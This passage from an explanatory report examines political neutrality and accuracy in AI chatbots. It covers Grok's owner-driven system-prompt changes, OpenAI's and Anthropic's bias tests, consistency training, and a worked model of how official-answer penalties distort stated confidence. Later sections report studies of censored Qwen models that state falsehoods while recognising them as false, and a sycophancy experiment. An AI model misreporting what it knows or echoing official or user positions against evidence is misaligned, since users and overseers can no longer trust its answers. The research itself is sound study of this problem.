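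The Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4 treated protest flyers about Xi Jinping and Donald Trump differently. Anthropic released that model before it published the new constitution, so the finding doesn't measure the effect of these rules.

### Grok and pressure from an owner

xAI's Grok is a useful comparison because the pressure on its answers has often come from the company's owner, Elon Musk, and because outsiders have been able to read many of the instructions involved. Four changes in 2025 concerned what Grok should treat as true.

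| Date | Instruction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Users found it; an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without asking, and xAI removed it |
| May | Give a specific response on a political topic, which led Grok to raise "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | xAI called it an unauthorised change and began publishing its system prompts |
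| Early July | Assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and don't avoid well-substantiated claims because they are "politically incorrect" | xAI deleted the line on political incorrectness within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages |
| Mid-July | Base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | xAI added this after users noticed Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering |

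Whether the early July instruction was reasonable depends on how a model interprets it. It required evidence for politically incorrect claims, and news reports can be biased, but a model told to assume bias isn't judging each report on its merits. xAI blamed the antisemitic messages mainly on a separate, outdated set of instructions that an update had accidentally reactivated. If so, Grok was also following instructions outside the prompt xAI had published.

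Musk's role is clearest in an episode The New York Times described in September 2025. That July, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation in reply to a user. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead, a long-standing concern of his. The question is a matter of judgment, so neither answer is simply false. But the complaint, the promise and the changed answer are all public and came within about a day of each other. That is much stronger evidence of what caused the change than anyone has for a revision of the Model Spec.

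### What caused OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's rules changed while American politicians were demanding less "woke" AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that the demands caused the changes. An example in OpenAI's spec may seem to support that link. A user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war and wants a one-word answer. Under the spec, the right answer is "Yes", and both "No" and a lecture about complexity are violations. Executive Order 14319 uses almost the same scenario as its example of a model gone wrong.

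The example was already in the February 2025 version of the spec, five months before Trump signed the order, so the order can't have caused it. More likely, OpenAI and the White House took the scenario from the same source, possibly the episode in early 2024 when people widely mocked Google's Gemini for its answer to a question about misgendering Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

This timing rules out the order as the cause, but not politics in general. OpenAI published the February 2025 version 23 days after Trump took office, and some of his allies had been accusing ChatGPT of political bias for years. A company can change its rules before a demand is made because it expects one.

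In January 2025, a week before the inauguration, OpenAI released a new version of a policy paper on the American AI industry. TechCrunch noticed that it no longer said models should aim to be "politically unbiased by default". OpenAI explained that it was streamlining the paper and that the Model Spec already covered objectivity. A company trying to please the incoming administration would have had an obvious reason to keep the phrase. OpenAI might instead have wanted to avoid a standard that critics could quote against it, but that would suggest caution rather than obedience. Because the motive is unclear, the deletion reveals little about the cause of the revisions.

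OpenAI says it changed its rules in response to user demand and experience, and The Verge reported that the company attributed the February 2025 update to feedback and research since the first version. OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said early results had influenced some of the changes, although the participants did not yet represent broad opinion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the spec, and the company adopted changes where they disagreed. These studies are evidence that users had some influence, but they don't show that users asked for "No topic is off limits", and OpenAI both ran them and decided which results to act on.

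The May 2024 draft is one strong piece of evidence that OpenAI's rules reflect its own convictions. It already included the instruction to be objective and the idea of allocating attention according to the support for each view, and Joe Biden was president at the time. The later versions are firmer and more detailed, but their basic approach to political questions is the same. Political pressure in 2025 can't explain why OpenAI adopted that approach, though it could explain why the company chose to emphasise it.

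The spec also leaves room for political considerations. One of its three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI lists policy, legal and global affairs staff among those who contribute to the text. The inputs it names as driving most updates include public feedback and changes in safety policy, but not requests from governments. An employee could argue for a change because officials would like it, and the published version would look the same as if a user had suggested it.

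Stronger evidence would have to come from inside OpenAI. A draft from before the November 2024 election that already contained "No topic is off limits" would suggest that the rule had little to do with anticipating Trump's policies. A message asking staff to change the rule before a meeting with officials would suggest political influence. The next change of administration will also test this, because rules that OpenAI adopted out of conviction should survive it.

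On the public evidence, the best explanation for OpenAI's rule on objectivity is that the company believes in it. The emphasis on intellectual freedom in February 2025 could reflect either user demand or anticipation of political pressure. Nothing published so far can separate the two, since many users and many Republican politicians wanted fewer refusals and less moralising. No public evidence shows that an American official demanded any particular change to the spec. OpenAI does, however, cite requests from governments as a reason for offering national versions under its localization policy.

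## Whether a model can be both politically neutral and accurate

OpenAI wants its models to be objective, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, and both companies want accurate answers. Whether a model can be neutral and accurate at the same time depends on what people mean by neutrality, and they use the word in at least four ways.

- **Equal treatment.** If two requests mirror each other and differ only in their political side, the model helps equally well with both.
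- **No stated opinion.** The model doesn't say which side it favours. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) describes chatbots behaving this way, although Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.
- **Equal space.** The model gives each side the same amount of room.
- **Proportion to the evidence.** The model gives each position as much weight as the evidence supports.

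### Four test cases

The table applies each meaning to four cases: a settled fact that one party disputes, an uncertain empirical question, a value question, and a place name changed by decree. The last is the Gulf of Mexico, which Trump ordered federal agencies to call the "Gulf of America" in January 2025. Mexico and most other countries kept the old name.

| Question | Equal treatment | No stated opinion | Equal space | Proportion to the evidence |
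|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Accurate if both claims face the same standard of proof, but not if both replies must be equally convincing | Accurate, unless naming the winner counts as an opinion | Inaccurate | Accurate: Joe Biden won |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Accurate | Accurate, but unhelpful if the model won't say which studies are better | Accurate only if the evidence is evenly split | Accurate, if the model states the uncertainty |
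| Is the death penalty just? | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict | Incomplete: evidence can show whether executions deter murder, not whether they are just |
| Gulf of Mexico or Gulf of America? | Possible, if the model treats every government's decrees alike | Impossible if the model uses only one name | Accurate but clumsy: both names every time | Incomplete: evidence shows who uses which name, not which to prefer |

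The place name is an odd case because a decree can make a statement true. The US government's official name for the gulf is now the Gulf of America, and an accurate model should say so if asked. But the decree doesn't settle which name the model should use when someone asks about hurricanes there. Equal treatment is the most useful guide. China publishes its own names for places in Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs and China claims. A model that adopts the US name because a government ordered it, but ignores China's names, treats the two governments unequally.

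Another problem with equal space is that somebody has to decide which sides get it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points out that giving every opinion an equal opportunity could mean including defences of Nazism, and concludes that real political neutrality is impossible. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) agrees but argues that developers can approximate neutrality.

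Other researchers measure where a model stands among the political parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. But the middle depends on which parties a country has, and a model could hold the middle position on a factual question and be wrong.

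### Training for truth and getting a political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first to test directly how neutrality and accuracy interact, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They tested whether training for truth alone would make a model lean to one side. They used reward models, which score each answer, because the scores are easy to compare.

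The researchers started with three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that had completed only the first stage of training. They trained each size to score true answers above false ones, separately on each of four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions designed to make models repeat misconceptions, and obvious truths and falsehoods written by other AI models. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset five times, on different splits of the data.

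They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements generated with GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences and not specifically on truth, also leaned left.

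The lean varied a lot by topic. Each figure below combines the overall effect in the researchers' regression with the effect for that topic. The units have no natural meaning, so the figures are useful only for comparing topics.

| Topic | Score of right-leaning statements minus left-leaning ones |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
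| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The table doesn't fit well with the explanation that the facts simply favour the left. Climate change is the topic on which scientific evidence most clearly supports one side's factual claims, yet its gap is less than a third of the gap for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. Also, most of the statements are about what governments should do, so they are neither true nor false, and a reward model trained on facts has to extrapolate to score them.

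Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. The first was that the datasets contained political material. The researchers searched for it with keywords, checked the results by hand, and found it in about 2% of the misconception questions and less than 1% of the other datasets. The lean remained after they removed this material. The second was that the reward models had learned superficial cues, such as false statements containing "not" more often. The researchers trained a very simple program that only counted words and short phrases, and it reproduced the lean for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets.

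These checks don't rule out differences in tone. In one sample pair, the left-leaning statement says clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one says subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A reward model that had learned to prefer constructive statements would favour the left-leaning one, and a program that counts short phrases could miss the difference in tone. The lean might also come from Pythia's initial training. The study of political content in training data found that models' political behaviour closely follows that data, but left the connection with factuality to future work.

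The experiment shows that training a model for truth can shift its scores on political statements that have little to do with the training material, but not that an accurate chatbot has to lean left. The models were small even for 2024, and nobody used their scores to train a chatbot.

### How developers measure neutrality

Developers have a commercial as well as a political reason to measure political bias. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Prompting the models to be more neutral made users trust them more. But people can trust an answer more even when it is no more accurate.

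OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, and each topic has five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One of the conservative questions about the border begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five kinds of bias:

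- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other where several legitimate views exist
- refusing political questions without a good reason

OpenAI found that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and code. If only one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

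None of the five scores measures whether an answer is true, so a model could do well by giving a false answer in calm, balanced language. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that the details of the test don't match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. The scores support his argument, since most of them concern how the model treats the user and presents opinions. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, which a chatbot would use to check many political facts.

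Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics, in forms such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model engages equally well with both sides, whether it acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. When the two models disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

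Six months later, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran newer models on Anthropic's public set of requests.

| Developer | Even-handedness, November 2025 | Even-handedness, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
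| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |

Grok's fall is striking, but the two columns aren't strictly comparable because different graders scored them. Anthropic also ran Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which can affect the results.

Anthropic's test doesn't check facts either, although the company lists "factual accuracy" among its goals for Claude's political answers. The test could even penalise accuracy on questions such as who won the 2020 election, because the grader looks for similar strength of evidence in both replies. The prompt pairs in the budget office's memorandum have the same weakness.

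In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. This is an improvement when the topic is a contested policy, such as the minimum wage, but not necessarily when it is a settled fact, such as who won the 2020 election. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers even-handedness in one section and factual errors in another. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither section's score measures how often the model gets political facts wrong.

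The developers' tests also use short, isolated requests, whereas ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that tested ChatGPT through users' own accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 American users asked it the same election questions with memory switched on and off. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party.

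### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, also tried to reduce political bias through training. They were concerned about bias that shows only when answers are compared. In their main example, a user asks GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and gets a long list of the religion's harms. When the user asks for the same criticism of Islam, the model declines to make a "blanket attack" and offers a narrower critique. The two replies are inconsistent, though either might be defensible alone.

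The researchers score this in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing of two mirrored answers match. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the model actually does what the user asked. They need both, because a model that hedges everything is consistent but useless, and a model that argues whatever the user wants is helpful but slanted each time. Their method, political consistency training, rewards both qualities at once:

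1. Take Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and have a language model pick out about 500 with a clear left-right divide.
2. Write 500 one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how bad strict abortion bans are for women's health", and 500 open ones of the form "Tell me about" a topic.
3. For each open request, have Gemini 3.1 Pro write one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The instructions forbid incorrect claims.
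4. Have the model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, answer the requests.
5. Have Gemini grade the answers. One-sided requests earn points for helpfulness only. For open requests, Gemini judges where the answer falls between the two slanted ones and whether it reaches a real conclusion.
6. Adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeat.

For open requests, the researchers multiply the points for balance by the points for substance, so a model can't score well just by being bland. A balanced answer with a real conclusion scores 4 × 3 = 12. A balanced answer that avoids a conclusion scores 4 × 1 = 4, less than the 2 × 3 = 6 for a substantial answer with a moderate slant, and an empty answer scores zero.

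The method worked well by the researchers' own measures, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

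The trained model also ranked first on average when three other AI systems acted as judges. On Anthropic's requests, its even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. The last two rows of the table show that a system prompt improved either balance or helpfulness but worsened the other. Training improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy before or after training, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. Such a test would be useful because the helpfulness judge gives high marks only to answers with specific evidence, such as dates and statistics, but isn't instructed to check whether that evidence is correct. A small model could learn to invent it. The judge also marks answers down for heavy hedging, even though hedging is sometimes right.

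The evaluation assumes that the two halves of each pair deserve similar treatment. One pair matches the left-wing commentator Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. An accurate answer about what is bad about Fuentes would include his Holocaust denial, which would have no counterpart in an accurate answer about Piker. A judge looking for symmetry could mistake this difference for bias.

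### When the two aims conflict

Neutrality and accuracy conflict when neutrality requires equal results but the evidence is unequal. Requiring equal space for both sides openly conflicts with accuracy when the facts are settled. Requiring equal treatment conflicts with accuracy if graders expect both replies to be equally persuasive, and banning opinions does so if officials or graders count an unwelcome fact as an opinion.

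Several developers and researchers think that careful definitions avoid a conflict between neutrality and accuracy. Phan and colleagues write that their training affects only the "contested gap" between left-wing and right-wing framings and keeps consensus positions. Their list of biased techniques includes false balance, so a judge who follows it should mark down an answer that treats a fringe claim as equal to a consensus. In their published rules, OpenAI and Anthropic also ask for balance only where a question is genuinely open. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* also says that settings for tone "don't change the facts". On this view, a model can be balanced about the death penalty and plain about the 2020 election, and most political questions are more like the death penalty.

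This is largely right, so the conflict affects fewer questions than critics of neutrality sometimes suggest. But Phan and colleagues' reward is highest at the midpoint between two slanted answers, and they concede that "the midpoint on any individual issue is not necessarily the consensus position". Other work also provides some evidence of a trade-off. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested prompts meant to reduce bias in news summaries. The prompt that improved neutrality most also made the models perform worse, while the others had little effect on performance.

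The definitions also depend on someone deciding which questions are settled, and this is often what the political dispute is about. The CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism moved a question from "settled" to "open" without new evidence. If a developer follows the CDC, it will mislead users, but if it follows the studies, it will look partisan to the CDC's defenders. The best available answer is to apply the same standard of evidence to every claim, whichever party it helps. This procedure is neutral, but its results will sometimes favour one side.

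Developers could measure how much accuracy a model loses in neutrality training by asking it several hundred political questions with well-established answers before and after the training and comparing the number of errors. Half the answers would be awkward for one party and half for the other. OpenAI's test, Anthropic's paired requests and the consistency training experiment all lacked such a before-and-after comparison of accuracy.

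## Whether political demands damage calibration

The usual tests of political neutrality measure neither accuracy nor confidence. A model could get every political fact right and still mislead people by sounding unsure of a well-established one. The argument that political demands cause this has three premises.

1. A political demand changes the reward a model gets in training for some of its answers.
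2. Training on the changed reward alters the confidence the model states, not just how often it refuses.
3. The demand does not depend on the evidence.
4. Therefore, on the affected topics, the model's stated confidence stops matching how often it is right.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true for some demands and false for others. A filter in an app doesn't change the model's confidence. If the company only trains the model to refuse some questions, the confidence expressed in its other answers may not change. And a demand for accuracy does depend on the evidence if officials use the evidence to judge accuracy.

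### How a penalty moves the best answer

Suppose that training requires a model to state the probability, *r*, that a claim is true. The claim is that the Chinese authorities have restricted the Uyghur language in schools, and the model's own estimate of its probability is *p* = 0.9. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the Brier score for this one claim: the squared error in *r*. The expected loss is

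*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't contain *r*, so the loss is lowest when *r* = *p*. Squared error therefore rewards an honest report, which is why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *ConfidenceBench* to test the confidence that models state.

Now suppose a government wants the model to give the claim an official value, *q*, and the developer adds a penalty of λ(*r* − *q*)² for departing from it. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with accuracy. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

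2(*r* − *p*) + 2λ(*r* − *q*) = 0, so *r* = (*p* + λ*q*)/(1 + λ).

The best report is now a weighted average of the evidence and the official value. If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and λ is 1, the best report is 0.5. The expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, an increase of 0.16, which is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other demands, with *p* still at 0.9.

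| Demand | Official value *q* | Weight λ | Best report *r* | Rise in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the claim | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Deny the claim, with a heavier penalty | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Treat both sides as equal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Treat both sides as equal, with a heavier penalty | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Affirm the claim | 0.9 | Any | 0.9 | 0 |

Enforced balance does less damage than enforced denial, but it still makes a well-supported claim sound doubtful. The argument needs its third premise because, as the last row shows, a demand does no harm where the official value happens to match the evidence.

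If the model's own estimates were calibrated, about 90% of the claims it now rated 50% likely would be true. The penalty keeps claims with the same official value in the right order, since a claim with more evidence still gets a higher number. But it makes comparisons with other topics misleading. The model would state 50% for the claim about Uyghur schools and 60% for an unrestricted claim with much weaker support.

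Being able to refuse can keep a model from giving users a distorted probability. In the first row of the table, answering has a total expected loss of 0.41 (0.25 in squared error and 0.16 in penalty), so refusing would be the better choice if its loss were lower. China's tests require refusal on one set of questions and limit it to 5% on another, so distorted confidence is more likely among the questions that a model has to answer.

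In real training, developers usually reward whole replies rather than stated probabilities, and the penalty may not grow smoothly. A fixed penalty for any report above 0.5 would have no effect until it exceeded 0.16, the score lost by moving from 0.9 to 0.5. The best report would then drop straight to 0.5. A model might therefore show no effect under mild pressure but a large one once the pressure increased slightly.

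### Why overall scores can hide the damage

Suppose 2% of the questions in a test concern restricted topics, and the model's stated confidence on them now differs by 0.4 from the share of its answers that are true. If those answers were calibrated before, the expected calibration error for the whole test can rise by at most 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. It may rise by less, because opposite errors at the same confidence level cancel out. The Brier score rises by only 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032.

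Few tests could detect a 0.008 increase in calibration error. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports an error of 0.097 for one model on 1,000 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.075 to 0.126, which is too wide to reveal such a small change. But someone who asks only about the restricted topics would still face an average gap of 0.4.

Developers often don't publish even an overall calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave a calibration score, although all nine reported results on dozens of other tests. They call their review an illustration, not a full survey. They note that most of these tests already record whether each answer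 is right, so a developer would only need to add a confidence score.

### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

Post-training has usually damaged a model's calibration before political demands reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as highly calibrated after its first stage of training but much worse calibrated on the same multiple-choice questions after post-training.

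*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage of training tends to produce calibration. If a model were consistently overconfident, lowering its probabilities would reduce its loss, so training tends to lower them. Post-training often uses other rewards that don't correct overconfidence in this way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) similarly concludes that theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning (training on rewards) but doesn't rule it out.

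Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide the clearest recent comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to test six models whose weights are public both before and after post-training. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the four options.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
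|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average, about 20 times the 0.008 in the example above. Poor calibration on a censored topic would therefore not be enough to show that censorship caused it.

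Part of the explanation may be the way developers grade models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns an average of 0.2 points and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so training to do well on such tests encourages confident guesses. A political penalty similarly gives the model an incentive to offer something other than an honest estimate. The second premise is therefore plausible, because if grading can distort a model's confidence unintentionally, rewards for official answers could too.

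But post-training doesn't have to damage calibration, and developers can repair some of the harm. Several studies have examined this, though their findings differ on which stage of post-training causes the harm.

- *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that one adjustment to a model's "temperature", which spreads its probabilities more evenly across the possible answers, largely fixed the calibration of models trained on human feedback.
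- *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) traced most of the harm to training on examples of good answers. Further training on human feedback added little.
- *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own confidence as the reward, which improved calibration on mathematical and multiple-choice questions without making the model less accurate.
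- *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that more training on example answers restored calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded, and brought the average calibration error down to 0.034.

A temperature adjustment would not repair the damage in the Uyghur example. The adjustment is the same for every topic, so it can correct general overconfidence but not a shift towards one government's position.

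### How well current models state their confidence

Users see the confidence a model states, not its internal probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models to answer 200 four-option questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, almost the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

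*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 mostly older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are.

Some newer models are still badly overconfident, though not all are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8% on a simple chart-reading test, but its accuracy was 84.3%. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and its accuracy was 97.1%.

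The gap was much larger on a task at the edge of a model's abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open math problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The estimates were still useful for choosing problems, since the model solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is harder than judging an answer already given, so the result is weak evidence about everyday questions. But it shows that a model's confidence can be far too high and still help identify which answers are more likely to be right. The same would be true of the model's confidence after the penalty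 in the Uyghur example.

### Models that can recognise their own false answers

The calculation with the penalty assumes that a model keeps its estimate, *p*, and changes only what it reports. The best evidence for this comes from Casademunt and colleagues' study of censored Chinese models. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including Tibet, Hong Kong and the Great Leap Forward, and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and tested two Qwen3 models on the other 90. To mark the replies, they listed more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another AI system check them.

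To detect false replies, researchers showed each model its own replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. To get more honest replies, they changed the prompts or trained the models further. One version of this training used general examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty score out of 100, original model | 42.8 | 17.2 |
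| Honesty score after honesty training | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| Known facts recovered from ten replies, original model | 69% | 26% |
| Known facts recovered after honesty training | 77% | 73% |
| Accuracy in judging its own replies | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy in judging the same replies | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Accuracy in the last two rows is the average of the share of false replies the judge caught and the share of true replies it passed, so random guessing would score 50%. Both censored models scored far higher.

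To mark a statement about Tiananmen as false, a model needs some information in its weights that contradicts it. If the model then makes the same false statement to a user, it is being dishonest rather than showing a lack of knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the models recognised the tone of official propaganda without knowing the facts, but the honesty training makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Its examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the smaller model the facts that it began to state.

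Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked the models directly whether their last reply had been inaccurate or biased, accuracy fell to 75.3% for the larger model and to 34.4%, worse than guessing, for the smaller one. This may be related to a bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on ordinary questions. The models they tested were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. The gap varied with how they asked about confidence.

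*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar split in DeepSeek's model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its final answers differed more from its reasoning on politically charged topics than on topics such as science. Only 12 of 646 sensitive topics produced an error message or an empty reply, so a count of blocked replies would have missed almost all of these differences.

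These results support the idea that political training can make what a model reports differ from what it has learned. They don't show how much the training changes a model's stated confidence, because Casademunt and colleagues did not ask the models for probabilities. The low honesty scores are also not typical, given how the researchers chose the questions. Some of the knowledge may also have been lost. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted about a fifth of the facts, compared with less than 1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

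### When training changes the knowledge itself

Official falsehoods in the first stage of training could have a different effect, because they might change *p* itself. Waight and colleagues have shown that state media in training data can change a model's answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives some evidence about which falsehoods a model is likely to absorb. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

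The models with 86 million weights assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions when the errors were random, and 48.8% when the errors followed one consistent rule. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%, so the models had a modest preference for truth over random errors and none over the consistent falsehood. In a separate experiment with another kind of consistent rule, the correct solutions got 55.6%, so consistency alone doesn't determine the result.

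State propaganda is more like a consistent rule than a set of random mistakes, since many outlets repeat the same account. But the effect seen in mathematical exercises may not carry over to politics, which is a very different subject, and large models have many other sources to compare. If it does carry over, the model would be honest but miscalibrated. It would state 50% because its own estimate was 50%, and asking it to check its replies would not reveal the error.

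### The closest experiment

No study appears to have measured a model's calibration on politically restricted topics before and after a developer imposed the restriction. Sahoo's experiment comes closest, although it wasn't about politics. He gave Qwen3-8B questions with a planted wrong answer. The model earned one point for agreeing with the wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could also earn up to half a point for using words that express certainty. A developer who rewarded a model for stating official falsehoods confidently would be doing much the same thing.

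After 750 training steps, the model's calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance), so calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. A standard statistical correction reduced the error to 0.042 for the retrained model and 0.060 for the original.

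This is not strong evidence that political training is harmless. Sahoo tested the model on school subjects and moral scenarios, not on the kind of question it had learned to get wrong, so the experiment mostly shows whether the damage spreads to other kinds of question. The training may also have been too weak. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three cases, and Sahoo thinks this resistance may explain the small effect. Finally, the argument about political demands concerns the confidence a model states in words, but Sahoo measured the probabilities inside the model.

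### Demands that leave calibration intact or improve it

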